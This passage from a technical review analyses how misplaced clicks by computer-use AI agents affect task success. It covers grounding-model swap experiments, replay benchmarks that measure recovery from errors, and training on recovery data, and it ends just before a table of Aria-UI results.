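The shares are much higher in studies that allow several labels. The counting rules alone would raise them, as the GIMP run shows. Agashe and colleagues count that run as both a grounding error and an execution error. Zhang and colleagues allow only one label, which would probably be grounding and interaction, but could be perception if the annotators decided that the agent had misread the icon. Under Dong and colleagues' rules, one judge might choose grounding because the wrong click came first, while another might blame the loop because the agent had undone that click. Dong and colleagues' two AI judges agreed only moderately on diagnoses, with a kappa of 0.41 (0 is chance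 and 1 is perfect agreement).

Studies also use "grounding" to mean different things. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), where a model and a human reviewer classified 604 failed runs, "context grounding" means matching a user's description or visual reference to the right item on a website. Errors in this matching account for 90.2% of failures in one of its three settings, but they concern which item to choose, not where to click. *OSReward* (2026) groups inaccurate coordinates with wrong keystrokes and invalid commands as "action errors", and its annotators can assign several error types to one failed run.

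The tasks also differ in target size and in how much planning they need. Even with identical tasks and labels, the share of failures caused by grounding would depend on how often agents fail for other reasons, so it can't be read as a grounding error rate. Suppose an agent fails 100 tasks, 10 of them because of grounding errors. If a new version plans better and halves the other 90 failures but clicks no more accurately, grounding's share of failures rises from 10% to 18% (10 of 55).

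### What labels can't establish about causation

A wrong click caused a failure only if the task would have succeeded with the right click, and an annotator reading a finished run has to guess whether it would have. In another run from Agashe and colleagues, the agent had to fill a spreadsheet column with "No. 1", "No. 2" and so on. It typed "1" instead of "No. 1", then failed to drag the small handle that copies a cell down the column, and kept trying. The failed drag was a clear grounding error, but even a perfect drag would have filled the column with the wrong values.

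Zhang and colleagues tested their labels by restarting Claude 4.5 Sonnet one step before the root-cause step in each of its 144 failed runs. Given the human diagnosis and correction, it completed 46 of the tasks (32%), compared with 20 (14%) when given only a record of its earlier actions. The diagnoses were clearly useful, but about two-thirds of the tasks still failed with them, so avoiding the labelled error was often either too hard for the agent or not enough to complete the task.

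A judge compared each of the 144 new runs with the original annotation and found that the agent had avoided the original error in 75. A new critical error appeared in 46 of those 75, leaving 29 with neither. Yet the agent completed 46 tasks, so at least 17 of the completed tasks must have contained either the original error or a new critical one. An error that a judge considers critical evidently doesn't always make the task fail. The results aren't broken down by category, so we can't tell from the reruns how many tasks better clicking alone would save.

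Studies of failed runs also leave out the wrong clicks that agents recover from. Agashe and colleagues mention a successful run in which the agent typed a word into the wrong field of a code editor, promptly corrected it and finished the task. If 20 of an agent's 40 failed runs and 30 of its 60 successful runs contain a missed click, missed clicks are equally common in both groups, and the labels give no evidence that they cause failure. For the same reason, the repair rate in the earlier formula can't be estimated from failed runs alone.

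Grounding errors can also become more likely because a run is already failing. Awadallah and colleagues found that failed runs were consistently longer than successful ones and often reached the limit of 100 steps. An agent that has misunderstood its task may take dozens of extra steps, and every extra click is another chance to miss.

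## Changing only the grounding model and measuring task success

Researchers can avoid the guesswork of labelling failures by rerunning the same tasks with a different grounding model. If the planner, prompts and step limit stay the same, the change in task success rate measures the effect of the new grounding model.

Changing only the grounding model measures wrong clicks by their effect on task success. A missed click that the agent repairs in time doesn't lower the success rate, but one that starts an action loop and ruins the task does, whatever label an annotator would have chosen. Comparing two imperfect grounding models doesn't show how much misplaced clicks lower the success rate in total, because that would take a grounding model that never missed.

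### Jedi and OSWorld-G

Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, trained two grounding models called Jedi, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They started from Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, and trained it on a dataset they built of 4 million examples. They collected icons from code repositories, websites and program files. For components such as sliders, they used a language model to write variations on standard interface code, and a program displayed the result and recorded each element's position. For whole layouts, they used design templates and screenshots of real applications.

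They also built a test, OSWorld-G, from screenshots of agents attempting OSWorld tasks. Annotators spent about half an hour on each of its 564 instructions, drawing a box around the target and checking unclear cases in the real software. Of these instructions, 54 can't be carried out on the screen shown, so the right answer is to refuse.

Jedi-3B scored 50.9% on OSWorld-G and Jedi-7B 54.1%, compared with 27.3% and 31.4% for the Qwen models they were built on. Jedi-7B scored highest when it could match words on the screen (65.9%) and lower on fine work such as placing the cursor between two letters (46.9%). It refused only 7.4% of the impossible instructions, although its training data included many examples of refusal.

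For whole tasks, GPT-4o was the planner. It received the task, the current screen and the action history, and wrote one instruction at a time for Jedi to carry out. The researchers ran each combination four times on both OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena, a similar live test on Windows. The table shows average task success rates.

| Step limit | OSWorld, Jedi-3B | OSWorld, Jedi-7B | Windows, Jedi-3B | Windows, Jedi-7B |
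|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 22.4% | 22.7% | 29.1% | 30.2% |
| 50 | 23.6% | 25.0% | 31.3% | 32.8% |
| 100 | 24.0% | 27.0% | 33.0% | 33.7% |

On OSWorld, the 15-step difference is small enough to be chance, but with 100 steps, the worst Jedi-7B run (25.6%) beat the best Jedi-3B run (25.2%). The gap didn't grow in the same way on Windows. One of Jedi-3B's 50-step runs there looks like a copy of a 15-step run, and without it the 50-step gap shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.6.

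The Jedi paper's main comparison is with GPT-4o choosing its own coordinates, which completed 5.0% of OSWorld tasks. With Jedi-7B choosing them, GPT-4o completed 27.0%, but those runs allowed up to 100 steps, so the 15-step figure of 22.7% is probably a fairer comparison. The published version of the paper reports a larger rise, from 23% to 51%, with OpenAI's o3 as the planner.

Jedi may have had an advantage in these tests because its training data included screenshots from agents' runs on both OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena. The improvement over GPT-4o might therefore be smaller in unfamiliar software. The comparison between Jedi-3B and Jedi-7B is fairer because both models were trained on the same data.

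### MMBench-GUI

*MMBench-GUI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests grounding and whole tasks in one benchmark. The grounding part has 3,574 instructions, of which half describe an element's appearance and position and half describe its function. The live part has 719 tasks in single applications and 248 that involve several. The two parts don't share all their applications and screens. For example, only the grounding part includes iPhone screens.

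GPT-4o found 2.9% of the elements in the grounding part, while UGround found 65.7%. The table gives task success rates in single applications. UI-TARS-1.5-7B can plan and ground by itself.

| Planner | Grounding model | 15 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 7.1% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4o | UGround-V1-7B | 19.4% | 25.1% |
| GPT-4o | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 20.9% | 26.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 20.2% | 23.0% |

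Most of these rates are reconstructed. The paper's supplement gives GPT-4o's 50-step success rate as 6.13% alone and 17.50% with UGround, but those figures are scores that give less credit to slower successes. Adding back the penalties listed elsewhere in the supplement produces the figures in the table. Other groups could not easily check the results because the configurations for the live tasks were not public when *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* appeared in January 2026.

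Wang and colleagues conclude that grounding matters more than planning. Replacing GPT-4o's own clicks with those of UI-TARS-1.5-7B added 17.25 points at 50 steps, while a stronger planner with similar grounding added only 3.58. But the grounding gain was measured from a model that could hardly click, while the planning gain was measured from one already trained to operate GUIs. With Jedi-7B as the grounding model, success on OSWorld rose from 27% to 51% when the planner changed from GPT-4o to o3. Those two results come from different versions of the paper, so the test conditions may have differed, but the gap is hard to reconcile with planning being a minor factor.

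### GoClick

A good grounding model can be very small. In *GoClick*, Li, Chen and Zhang (2026) built one with 230 million parameters and another with 800 million, and tested the larger under GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash. The tests used recorded screens, so they measured step success rather than task success.

| Test | Planner | Click accuracy, planner alone → with GoClick | Step success, planner alone → with GoClick |
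|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl | GPT-4o | 14.0% → 53.3% | 19.5% → 42.5% |
| AndroidControl | Gemini 2 Flash | 11.4% → 49.8% | 20.6% → 42.9% |
| GUIAct-Web | GPT-4o | 5.1% → 62.0% | 18.2% → 50.5% |
| GUIAct-Mobile | GPT-4o | 28.8% → 29.6% | 28.1% → 34.6% |

In the first three rows, step success rose by 0.57 to 0.59 points for each extra point of click accuracy. That ratio mostly reflects the share of steps that require finding an element, which is about 56% in AndroidControl and 61% in GUIAct. Because the tests are offline, they don't measure compounding.

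On GUIAct-Mobile, step success rose by 6.5 points but click accuracy rose by only 0.8, so better clicking can't explain most of the gain. Adding a grounding model also changes what the planner has to write, and that may have improved its other actions.

### From element accuracy to task success

Suppose the planner would complete a share $c$ of tasks if every click landed. Suppose also that each task contains $m$ clicks that must land the first time, each with probability $a$. The product rule then gives a task success rate of

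$$S = c\,a^m$$

If only the grounding model changes, $c$ stays the same and cancels out when we divide one success rate by the other:

$$\frac{S_2}{S_1} = \left(\frac{a_2}{a_1}\right)^m, \qquad m = \frac{\ln(S_2/S_1)}{\ln(a_2/a_1)}$$

So each swap gives an estimate of $m$, even though nobody knows how good the planner is. All the swaps below use GPT-4o as the planner. The Jedi paper doesn't give GPT-4o's own element accuracy, so the second row uses Li and colleagues' figure for ScreenSpot-v2, a revised version of ScreenSpot.

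| Swap | Element accuracy | Task success | Points of success per point of accuracy | Implied $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → UGround, MMBench-GUI, 50 steps | 2.9% → 65.7% | 9.4% → 25.1% | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o → Jedi-7B, OSWorld, 15 steps | 20.4% → 91.7% | 5.0% → 22.7% | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Jedi-3B → Jedi-7B, OSWorld, 15 steps | 50.9% → 54.1% | 22.4% → 22.7% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Jedi-3B → Jedi-7B, OSWorld, 50 steps | 50.9% → 54.1% | 23.6% → 25.0% | 0.4 | 0.9 |
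| Jedi-3B → Jedi-7B, OSWorld, 100 steps | 50.9% → 54.1% | 24.0% → 27.0% | 0.9 | 2.0 |

Task success rose only as much as it would if two clicks or fewer had to land the first time, though most of these tasks probably need more clicks than that. If ten clicks had to land the first time, switching from Jedi-3B to Jedi-7B would have multiplied the success rate by 1.8, but the largest actual increase was a factor of 1.13. At 54.1% accuracy per click, the agent would also have completed at most 0.2% of these ten-click tasks.

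One likely reason is that OSWorld-G contains more hard targets than ordinary tasks do. Most clicks in ordinary tasks may be on buttons that both Jedi models hit. Agents also repair some of their misses, and some tasks need few clicks or none. GPT-4o completed 9.4% of the MMBench-GUI tasks while finding only 2.9% of elements, presumably by using the keyboard where it could. The swaps don't separate these explanations, so a low $m$ doesn't measure how often agents recover.

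How much task success rises with each point of grounding accuracy also depends on which grounding test measures the accuracy. GPT-4o scored 2.9% on MMBench-GUI and 20.4% on ScreenSpot-v2. A rule such as "four points of accuracy add one point of success" would therefore be unsafe to apply to another agent or benchmark.

### When better clicking stops helping

The product rule predicts that each extra point of click accuracy raises task success by more than the one before. If a planner would complete 30% of tasks with perfect clicks, and each task needs 20 correct clicks, the agent completes 11% of tasks at 95% accuracy per click, 25% at 99%, and 30% at 100%. The last point of accuracy adds the most, but it adds only about 5 percentage points of task success, because the other 70% of tasks fail however well the agent clicks.

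With a planner that would complete 90% of tasks, the same improvement in click accuracy from 95% to 99% adds 41 points to task success instead of 14. Better planning can therefore increase the gain from accurate clicking. The Jedi results are consistent with this, since o3 gained 28 points from Jedi-7B and GPT-4o gained 22. But a better planner may also detect and repair more of its misses, which would make each miss less harmful.

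Clicking accuracy does not seem to be the main limit on tasks that span several applications. On OSWorld's multi-application tasks, GPT-4o averaged 10.9% with Jedi-3B and 12.0% with Jedi-7B at 100 steps. On MMBench-GUI, GPT-4o with UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 26.6% on single-application tasks and 8.8% on tasks across several. Wang and colleagues blame poor memory for information from the previous application and missing actions, such as a command for switching browser tabs, neither of which a more accurate grounding model would fix.

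Average accuracy can also hide failures on the actions that most affect task success. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found in *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use* that a relatively small fraction of complex interactions causes a disproportionate share of advanced models' failures. If a new grounding model improves on ordinary buttons but still can't drag a slider, its element accuracy may rise a lot while task success hardly changes. A model that improves only on the rare operations could raise task success a lot with little change in element accuracy.

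### What else changes with the grounding model

A new grounding model may understand instructions better as well as aim better. Xie, Deng and colleagues examined the role of understanding by rewriting the OSWorld-G instructions so that they required almost no knowledge of software. For example, they changed "Open the filter function for search settings" to an instruction to click the button with a funnel icon beside the search settings bar. Accuracy generally rose, so some of the original errors came from missing software knowledge, such as what a filter button looks like. Swapping in a model that has this knowledge raises the success rate, even if the model is no better at hitting an element it has already identified.

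Some planners also work better with certain grounding models. On GUIAct-Web, GPT-4o's clicks through GoClick hit the right target 62.0% of the time when GPT-4o described the intended action, but 57.2% when it described the element's function. A planner that usually writes functional descriptions would make GoClick look worse than it is. Testing several planners with several grounding models would show how much the ranking of grounding models depends on the planner.

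The planners in all these swaps date from 2024 and 2025, and agents have improved a lot since. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed a single run by Claude Fable 5, without a separate grounding model, at 86.0%. Perfect grounding could add at most 14 points to that score, and only if misplaced clicks caused every remaining failure. OSWorld 2.0 would be a better benchmark for repeating the experiment with a current planner, because Qwen-CUA still failed most of its tasks.

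## Replaying an agent's own mistake and letting it continue

Researchers can measure the effect of a single mistake by rebuilding the state of the computer shortly after an agent makes it, letting an agent continue from there, and checking whether it still finishes the task. Swapping in a new grounding model can't isolate that effect, because it changes every click in the run. Bu and colleagues used this replay method on OSWorld tasks in their benchmark GUI-RobustEval. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) used it in *CUA-Recovery* on much longer tasks, where a mistake can stay hidden for dozens of steps.

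### From a failed run to a test

Both groups follow roughly the same procedure:

1. They find the root-cause step of a failed run, where things first went wrong.
2. They repair any unrelated mistakes before that step, so that the run has only one root cause.
3. They restore the computer to its starting state and replay the recorded actions, up to a chosen number of steps after the root-cause step. That number is the error depth.
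4. They give an agent the task, the current screen and the history, without telling it that anything has gone wrong.
5. They let the agent continue and check whether it completes the task.

In the slide transition example, suppose the click on slide 2 at step 1 missed. At error depth 0, the agent takes over with slide 1 still selected and nothing else wrong. At depth 3, it takes over after the original agent has opened the menu, opened the panel and applied Fade to slide 1. The agent taking over has to remove that transition as well as add the right one, and its history contains four steps that all look successful.

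Replay only works if the software responds the same way every time. Both groups therefore switch off automatic updates and notifications, and people check that the replayed state matches the original.

An agent can be made to continue from its own mistake or from another agent's. Bu and colleagues collected mistakes from 12 agents and gave every tested agent the same set, converting the recorded actions into each agent's format. This makes the agents comparable, but it gives them histories they might never have produced. Hu and colleagues mainly gave each agent its own failures, which is more realistic, but the agents then face different problems.

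Both groups also measure error awareness. A judge model reads what the agent writes just after taking over and classifies whether the agent has recognised an earlier mistake. In Bu and colleagues' work, the judge's verdicts matched human ones at least 96% of the time. An agent that fixes the problem without mentioning it would still count as unaware.

### Success after one to five wrong steps

GUI-RobustEval has 1,216 test cases covering 11 error types at depths of 0, 1, 3 and 5. The table gives task success rates averaged over three runs. The last two columns show the share of depth-0 success that each agent kept at depth 5 and how often it detected the error.

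| Agent | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Success kept | Errors noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 48% | 33.9% |
| GPT 5.1 with Jedi-7B | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% | 52% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 61% | 65.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.6% | 34.2% | 27.8% | 23.3% | 59% | 38.0% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 25.9% | 57% | 50.3% |
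| OpenCUA-7B | 40.7% | 30.3% | 23.3% | 19.0% | 47% | 46.3% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7% | 15.6% | 8.1% | 10.4% | 36% | 5.9% |

Bu and colleagues describe depth 0 in two ways. In their account of the method, the agent takes over just after the root-cause step, but in their experimental setup and appendix, it takes over after a run of correct steps. A worked example in their conference slides fits the second description, because the replay at "Error Depth 5" contains five wrong steps, including the root-cause step. So depth 0 probably means that nothing has gone wrong yet, and depth 1 that the agent takes over right after the mistake, the point Hu and colleagues call depth 0.

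If so, dividing each success rate by the one at depth 0 gives a rough repair rate. Apart from GUI-Owl-7B, the agents in the table repair 71–86% of mistakes when they take over immediately, but only 47–61% after five wrong steps. Delay can therefore matter a great deal. For 20-step tasks with 95% accuracy per step, the repair formula gives a success rate of 82% if the agent repairs 80% of its errors, and 63% if it repairs 55%. Agents probably repair a larger share of their mistakes in general than in this benchmark, because it takes every mistake from a failed run, and mistakes that agents easily recover from are less likely to end in failure.

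GPT 5.1 noticed about a third of errors whether or not Jedi chose where to click, but with Jedi it completed more than twice as many tasks at every depth. Bu and colleagues conclude that a separate grounding model helps the agent act on the errors it notices. But if depth 0 contains no error, most of that gap existed before any error occurred. Between depths 0 and 5, GPT 5.1's success rate fell by 52% without Jedi and 48% with it. More accurate clicking seems to help with repairs about as much as it helps with everything else.

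Agents that noticed more errors generally kept more of their success rate, although OpenCUA-7B is an exception. Agents had slightly fewer steps left at greater depths, because the replayed steps counted toward the 50-step limit.

### Mistakes that stay hidden for longer

Hu and colleagues wanted tasks in which a mistake could spread from one application to another. They started with MyPCBench, a simulated personal computer with up to 17 applications, including a bank, a calendar and an online shop. A system called ReRail joins the benchmark's tasks so that the result of one becomes an input to the next. It runs each joined task in advance and records the correct value at every step, which helps locate where an agent's run goes wrong.

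In one failure, a document listed ten award categories, but the agent EvoCUA-32B counted nine. It therefore ordered nine trophies in the simulation.

Six agents produced 619 failed runs on 100 tasks, and the researchers turned those runs into 2,250 test states at depths from 0 to 25. The agents could take up to 100 further steps and saw the 20 most recent screenshots. According to the paper, Pass@3 in the table is the share of states from which the agent completed the task in at least one of three runs.

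| Agent | States, all depths | Errors noticed, by depth | Pass@3, depth 0 | Depth 10 | Depth 20 | Depth 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 69 | 16.2–32.3% | 20.1% | 20.9% | 25.5% | 18.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 18.8–44.0% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 7.8–18.5% | 11.6% | 7.4% | 23.1% | 9.1% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 613 | 21.8–32.7% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 571 | 14.3–25.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
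| OpenCUA-72B | 683 | 14.1–26.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

No agent noticed more than 44.0% of errors at any depth, and the highest Pass@3 was 25.5%. The Pass@3 figures may understate success, because a separate breakdown shows one agent completing the task in more than 31% of individual runs. The chance of succeeding at least once in three runs can't be lower than the chance of succeeding in one. Either the two sets of results were scored differently, or Pass@3 required all three runs to succeed, as a passage in the appendix suggests.

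Noticing the error helped only a little. Averaged across the six agents, 15.6% of individual runs succeeded when the agent noticed the error and 12.2% when it didn't. Agents often identified a problem but left the affected data unchanged or fixed only some of the problem's consequences.

The annotators also recorded each failure's error horizon, the number of steps between the root-cause step and the first point where the error can be recognised. The median was 17 steps, and 78.1% of errors took at least three steps to become recognisable. In one run, Kimi-K3 had to place the user's usual Sweetgreen order. It failed to open the order history at step 3 but carried on. The error became clear only at step 43, when the agent wrongly reported that it had finished.

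In 60% of the failures with a known horizon, the first clear evidence appeared at the last step. The median of 17 therefore partly reflects how long the agents ran, and a shorter step limit would probably have produced shorter horizons.

Success doesn't fall steadily with depth in these results, probably for two reasons. First, the stronger agents failed less often, so they have few states to take over. GPT 5.5 has only 69 across all six depths, so a change of a few points means little. Second, the deeper tests contain different failures. Hu and colleagues dropped a failure from the deeper tests if the run had already ended or the error had already become clear, so the number of states falls from 602 at depth 0 to 231 at depth 25, and only long-hidden errors remain. For example, a misplaced click that shows on the next screen wouldn't be in the test at depth 5.

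### Where misplaced clicks fit in

GUI-RobustEval's results by error type show more clearly what happens after a misplaced click. The success rates below are averages over five agents and all depths, and one failure can have several labels.

| Type of error | Failures with this label | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Typing error | 21 | 45.4% |
| Wrong screen element | 64 | 43.1% |
| Action with no effect | 68 | 42.6% |
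| Grounding failure (right action, inaccurate click or drag) | 105 | 35.2% |
| Skipped step | 67 | 28.6% |
| Wrong shortcut, command or function | 50 | 23.1% |
| Lack of knowledge about the software | 31 | 22.9% |
| Wrong value or option | 36 | 22.8% |
| Misunderstood task | 23 | 16.7% |
| Wrong file, cell range or slide | 40 | 12.7% |
| Failure to stop when finished | 13 | 11.1% |

Agents recovered from grounding failures more often than from planning mistakes, but less often than from the other low-level errors. This is possibly because an agent that misses a target usually has to hit the same target again, so it may notice the miss and still be unable to correct it.

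The differences between error types may partly reflect task difficulty. Agents may misunderstand the goal mostly on difficult tasks, which they would often fail anyway. If depth 0 contains no error, the averages also include runs that started without one. A fairer comparison would divide the success rate for each error type by the success rate on the same tasks without the error.

In CUA-Recovery, planning and perception errors were the root cause of 57.3% of failures. Execution errors accounted for 19.1%, including 6.0% for grounding failures. The grounding figure is close to the 7% and 12% that Dong et al. and Zhang et al. found when they allowed one label per run. Some misplaced clicks may have been counted as ineffective actions, a separate category that accounts for another 12.6%. Four of the six agents could also use the command line, so they may have needed fewer clicks than an agent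 that works only through the screen.

Hu and colleagues describe execution errors as visible on the next screen, while planning and perception errors can surface much later. They don't report how long each type takes to surface, but the distinction makes sense. A click that opens the wrong menu shows up in the next screenshot, but if an agent mistakenly uses last year's figures, every later screen can look normal.

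A misplaced click should therefore compound mainly when the agent doesn't notice it, or when the click changes saved data before the agent can react. In one CUA-Recovery failure, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had opened a box for writing a social network post, but the box didn't have keyboard focus. The text went into the browser's search bar and the box stayed empty. This is the focus error from the diagram of four outcomes. It was visible straight away, but the agent missed it and typed the text again without clicking in the box first.

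A stray click can also lead to a bad plan. In a case from Bu and colleagues, an agent had to install a code editor extension from a local file. It didn't realise it had already opened the Extensions view, so it tried to click the Extensions icon again and opened the File menu instead. It looked for the installation command in that menu, couldn't find it, and gave up on its original plan, opening the extension as an ordinary file. An annotator who saw only the end of this run would probably blame the agent's knowledge of the editor.

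An accurate click on the wrong target can be harder to recover from than a missed click. In another CUA-Recovery run, an agent had to create five events in a shared web calendar but clicked the icon for the computer's local calendar. It hit the icon it was aiming for, and five events appeared on the screen, but they were in the wrong calendar and nobody received an invitation.

### Damaged state or misleading history

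Success may fall with depth for at least two reasons. With each step, the computer moves further from where it should be, so the agent has more to undo. The history also contains more wrong actions, which the agent may take as evidence that the plan is working. Bu and colleagues suggest that both contribute, but their test changes both at once, so it can't show how much each contributes.

An experiment could separate them by combining two states of the computer with two histories, using the same failures in every cell:

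| | History without the wrong steps | History with the wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Computer restored to just before the mistake | A | B |
| Computer five steps after the mistake | C | D |

Comparing A with C would show the effect of the damaged state, and comparing A with B the effect of the misleading history. Comparing C with D would show whether wrong steps in the history still do harm once the state is damaged. They might help, because the agent can see from them what it has to undo. If Bu and colleagues' depth 0 contains no error, their comparison of depths 0 and 5 is roughly a comparison of A with D.

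In B and C, the history doesn't match the computer. The agents in all four cells should therefore receive the same note saying that the record may be incomplete or out of date. They should also have the same number of steps left. With 300 failures and one run in each cell, the standard error of a difference between two cells would be about 4 percentage points, so detecting small effects would take repeated runs. To study clicks, the researchers could use only failures that began with a misplaced click.

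Bang, Park and colleagues come closest to this experiment in *Lost in Recovery* (2026), which studies whether an agent can return the computer to an earlier state after an error. In their controlled tests, they took successful runs, prompted the agent to make a deliberate mistake, and let it try to get back. They then replayed the rest of the successful run, and counted the state as restored if those actions still completed the task and the screen matched the original.

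Agents rarely restored the earlier state without being asked. An explicit instruction to do so raised the recovery rate by an average of 17.86 percentage points. The researchers then added a recovery stage to Qwen3.5-9B's ordinary task attempts and varied the history the model received during recovery.

| History during recovery | Task success rate |
|---|---|
| No recovery stage | 39.4% |
| No history | 40.2% |
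| Everything, including the wrong steps | 40.5% |
| A summary of the steps up to the state to restore | 41.1% |
| The full steps up to the state to restore | 44.3% |

The full record of the correct steps raised task success by 4.9 points, but a record that also included the wrong steps raised it by only 1.1 points. This comparison resembles the one between C and D, and suggests that wrong steps in the history are themselves harmful. But the result comes from one model and three runs. The model was also told that it had to go back and which screen to restore, so an agent without that information might react differently.

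Attempts to recover can also make things worse. When the history was a summary, the recovery stage lowered the average success rate of EvoCUA-32B from 54.9% to 51.6% and that of UI-TARS-1.5-7B from 17.3% to 15.7%. Each average comes from only two runs, so these drops may be due to chance. In some of the failed recoveries, the agent carried on as if it had restored the earlier screen when it hadn't. One agent, for example, scrolled to find a font in a menu that was no longer open.

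### Training agents to recover

Ross and colleagues' work on imitation learning suggests that training a policy on its own mistakes can keep losses from growing with the square of the task's length. Both benchmarks include a method for producing such training data.

Bu and colleagues' method, RoTS (Robustness-driven Trajectory Synthesis), has an agent attempt a task four times, then extends these attempts into a tree of 68. It returns to points in successful attempts where the agent's next action is often wrong, to find new mistakes. It also returns to errors in failed attempts. A second model compares these errors with neighbouring attempts and writes advice on how to recover. A recovery agent follows the advice, and other models filter out incorrect steps.

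In one training example, an agent types a hue of 5.5 into GIMP without first selecting the old value, which leaves "55155.9" in the box. In the recovery step, the agent selects everything in the box so that whatever it types next replaces it.

Bu and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-VL on 800,000 training steps. The larger one, RoTS-32B, detected 58.8% of the errors in GUI-RobustEval and retained 67% of its depth-0 success rate at depth 5, more than any other agent they tested. On OSWorld, it completed 47.4% of tasks, compared with 3.9% for the model it was fine-tuned from. Most of that gain probably comes from learning to operate a GUI at all.

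A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the recovery data. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 steps each time and changed only the share in which the agent reflects on an earlier error. The slides by Bu and colleagues give the resulting OSWorld scores:

| Share of reflection steps | Task success rate | Tasks completed in all four runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
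| 5% | 19.2% | 12.2% |
| 10% | 21.4% | 14.1% |
| 15% | 20.4% | 13.1% |
| 20% | 18.6% | 11.5% |
| 30% | 14.8% | 7.8% |

A moderate amount of reflection helped, but at 30% the agent did worse than with none. Too much may teach an agent to see errors that aren't there. Even RoTS's final models sometimes saw such errors. In one task, the agent had to find discounted shirts on a shopping site. The right page hadn't finished loading, so the agent took it for the wrong one and went back twice.

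Adding data from agents' mistakes helped more than adding people's reflections on their own errors. The reflections raised success on GUI-RobustEval from 10.4% to 11.5% when added to a set of human demonstrations, while the same amount of RoTS data raised it to 19.5%. The mistakes in the RoTS data came from agents other than the model being trained, so an agent may not need to learn from its own errors. Short recoveries provided most of the benefit. Success reached 20.7% when training included only recoveries of up to five steps, compared with 22.1% with no limit and 12.1% with no recovery data.

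ReRail's training data consists of complete recoveries from longer failures. The base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, gets a hint that identifies the wrong step, then tries to finish the task from there. If it keeps failing, it gets more detailed hints, and eventually a stronger model takes one turn. ReRail keeps the first continuation that passes an automatic check and removes the hint before training, so the model has to learn to find the error without help.

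Hu and colleagues compared 8,577 of these recoveries with a similar amount of training on successful runs of the same tasks.

| Training data | Errors noticed | Pass@3 after an error | Pass@3 from a clean start, MyPCBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 0.2% | 9.2% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 1.9% | 24.5% |

Recovery data helped far more than extra practice on the same tasks. It raised Pass@3 from 24.1% to 34.9% on Odysseys, a set of live web tasks from outside the training environment. On Kimi-K3's own failures, the trained model did better than Kimi-K3 at depth 0 (16.6% against 11.6%) but worse at depth 20 (15.2% against 23.1%).

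Every ReRail example begins with an error, but this doesn't necessarily contradict RoTS's finding that 10% reflection is best. RoTS counts the individual steps in which the agent reflects on a mistake, while a ReRail example continues to the end of the task, so many of its steps are probably ordinary work after the repair.

ReRail improved awareness of errors more reliably than recovery from old mistakes. On its base model's failures, the ReRail model noticed 29.0% of errors at depth 25, up from 15.6%, but its Pass@3 was still zero. RoTS improved both. Training on its data produced 32.1% awareness and 22.1% task success on GUI-RobustEval, compared with 19.9% and 12.1% for the same amount of data from ordinary repeated attempts. Only Bu and colleagues report results for misplaced clicks separately. RoTS-32B completed 42.7% of tasks after a grounding failure, while the five other agents averaged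 35.2%. This 7.5-point gain was smaller than the 11.3-point gain after actions that had no effect, perhaps because an agent can learn to notice a missed click without learning to click more accurately.

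## Offline tests of whether action history helps a model find the element

An agent that notices a missed click still has to hit the target on its next attempt. A record of earlier actions could help the model locate an element that its instruction already names, or help it choose which element to use next. Only tests that supply a correct instruction at every step can separate these two effects.

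In December 2024, Yang and colleagues ran an early direct test of whether action history helps a model find the element, using their grounding model Aria-UI. They compared its training data with six earlier GUI grounding datasets, none of which included action history.

### Turning recorded tasks into training examples

To learn from history, a grounding model needs examples that each include a history, an instruction and the correct point on the screen. Yang and colleagues built 992,000 of these from 50,800 recorded phone tasks in five public collections. Nearly half the examples come from Android in the Wild, where tasks average about 10 steps, and another 269,000 come from GUI-Odyssey.

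Most of the recordings lacked proper descriptions of the steps. A typical entry gave the coordinates of a click but not the name of the button. The researchers filled the gap as follows:

1. A vision-language model received two pictures of the clicked element, one showing it alone and one showing it in its surroundings with a red box around it. The model wrote a detailed description of the element's appearance, function and position.
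2. A language model turned that description into short instructions. For example, a description of a bright red "subscribe" button with a bell icon became "subscribe to ChefMaria's channel".
3. Fixed rules turned swipes and typing into sentences.
4. The instructions for earlier steps became the history for each later step.

The textual examples contain the overall task and all earlier actions, and the interleaved examples add one, two or three earlier screenshots. The published version of Yang and colleagues' paper includes an example in which the task involves looking for locks in the Etsy shopping app. The history records that the agent opened the app and clicked the search bar, and Aria-UI now has to find "the lock displayed on the screen". The five collections contain about 480,000 steps, so each step appears in two examples on average, presumably with different forms of history.

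These histories are more reliable than the ones a live agent writes. The model that described each click was shown which element the person had hit, so even a misclick would be named correctly. A live agent usually records the element it intended to click, which may not be the one it hit. Aria-UI therefore had little chance to learn that a history can be wrong.

Aria-UI's training had two phases, both on 64 GPUs. The first took 18 hours and trained the model to find elements on single screenshots. The second took 6 hours and used the history examples, plus an extra 20% of single-screenshot examples to preserve the model's general grounding ability.

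### A gain of about two points

In the tests, the textual variant of Aria-UI received every earlier action. The interleaved variant also received one earlier screenshot. The table shows element accuracy.

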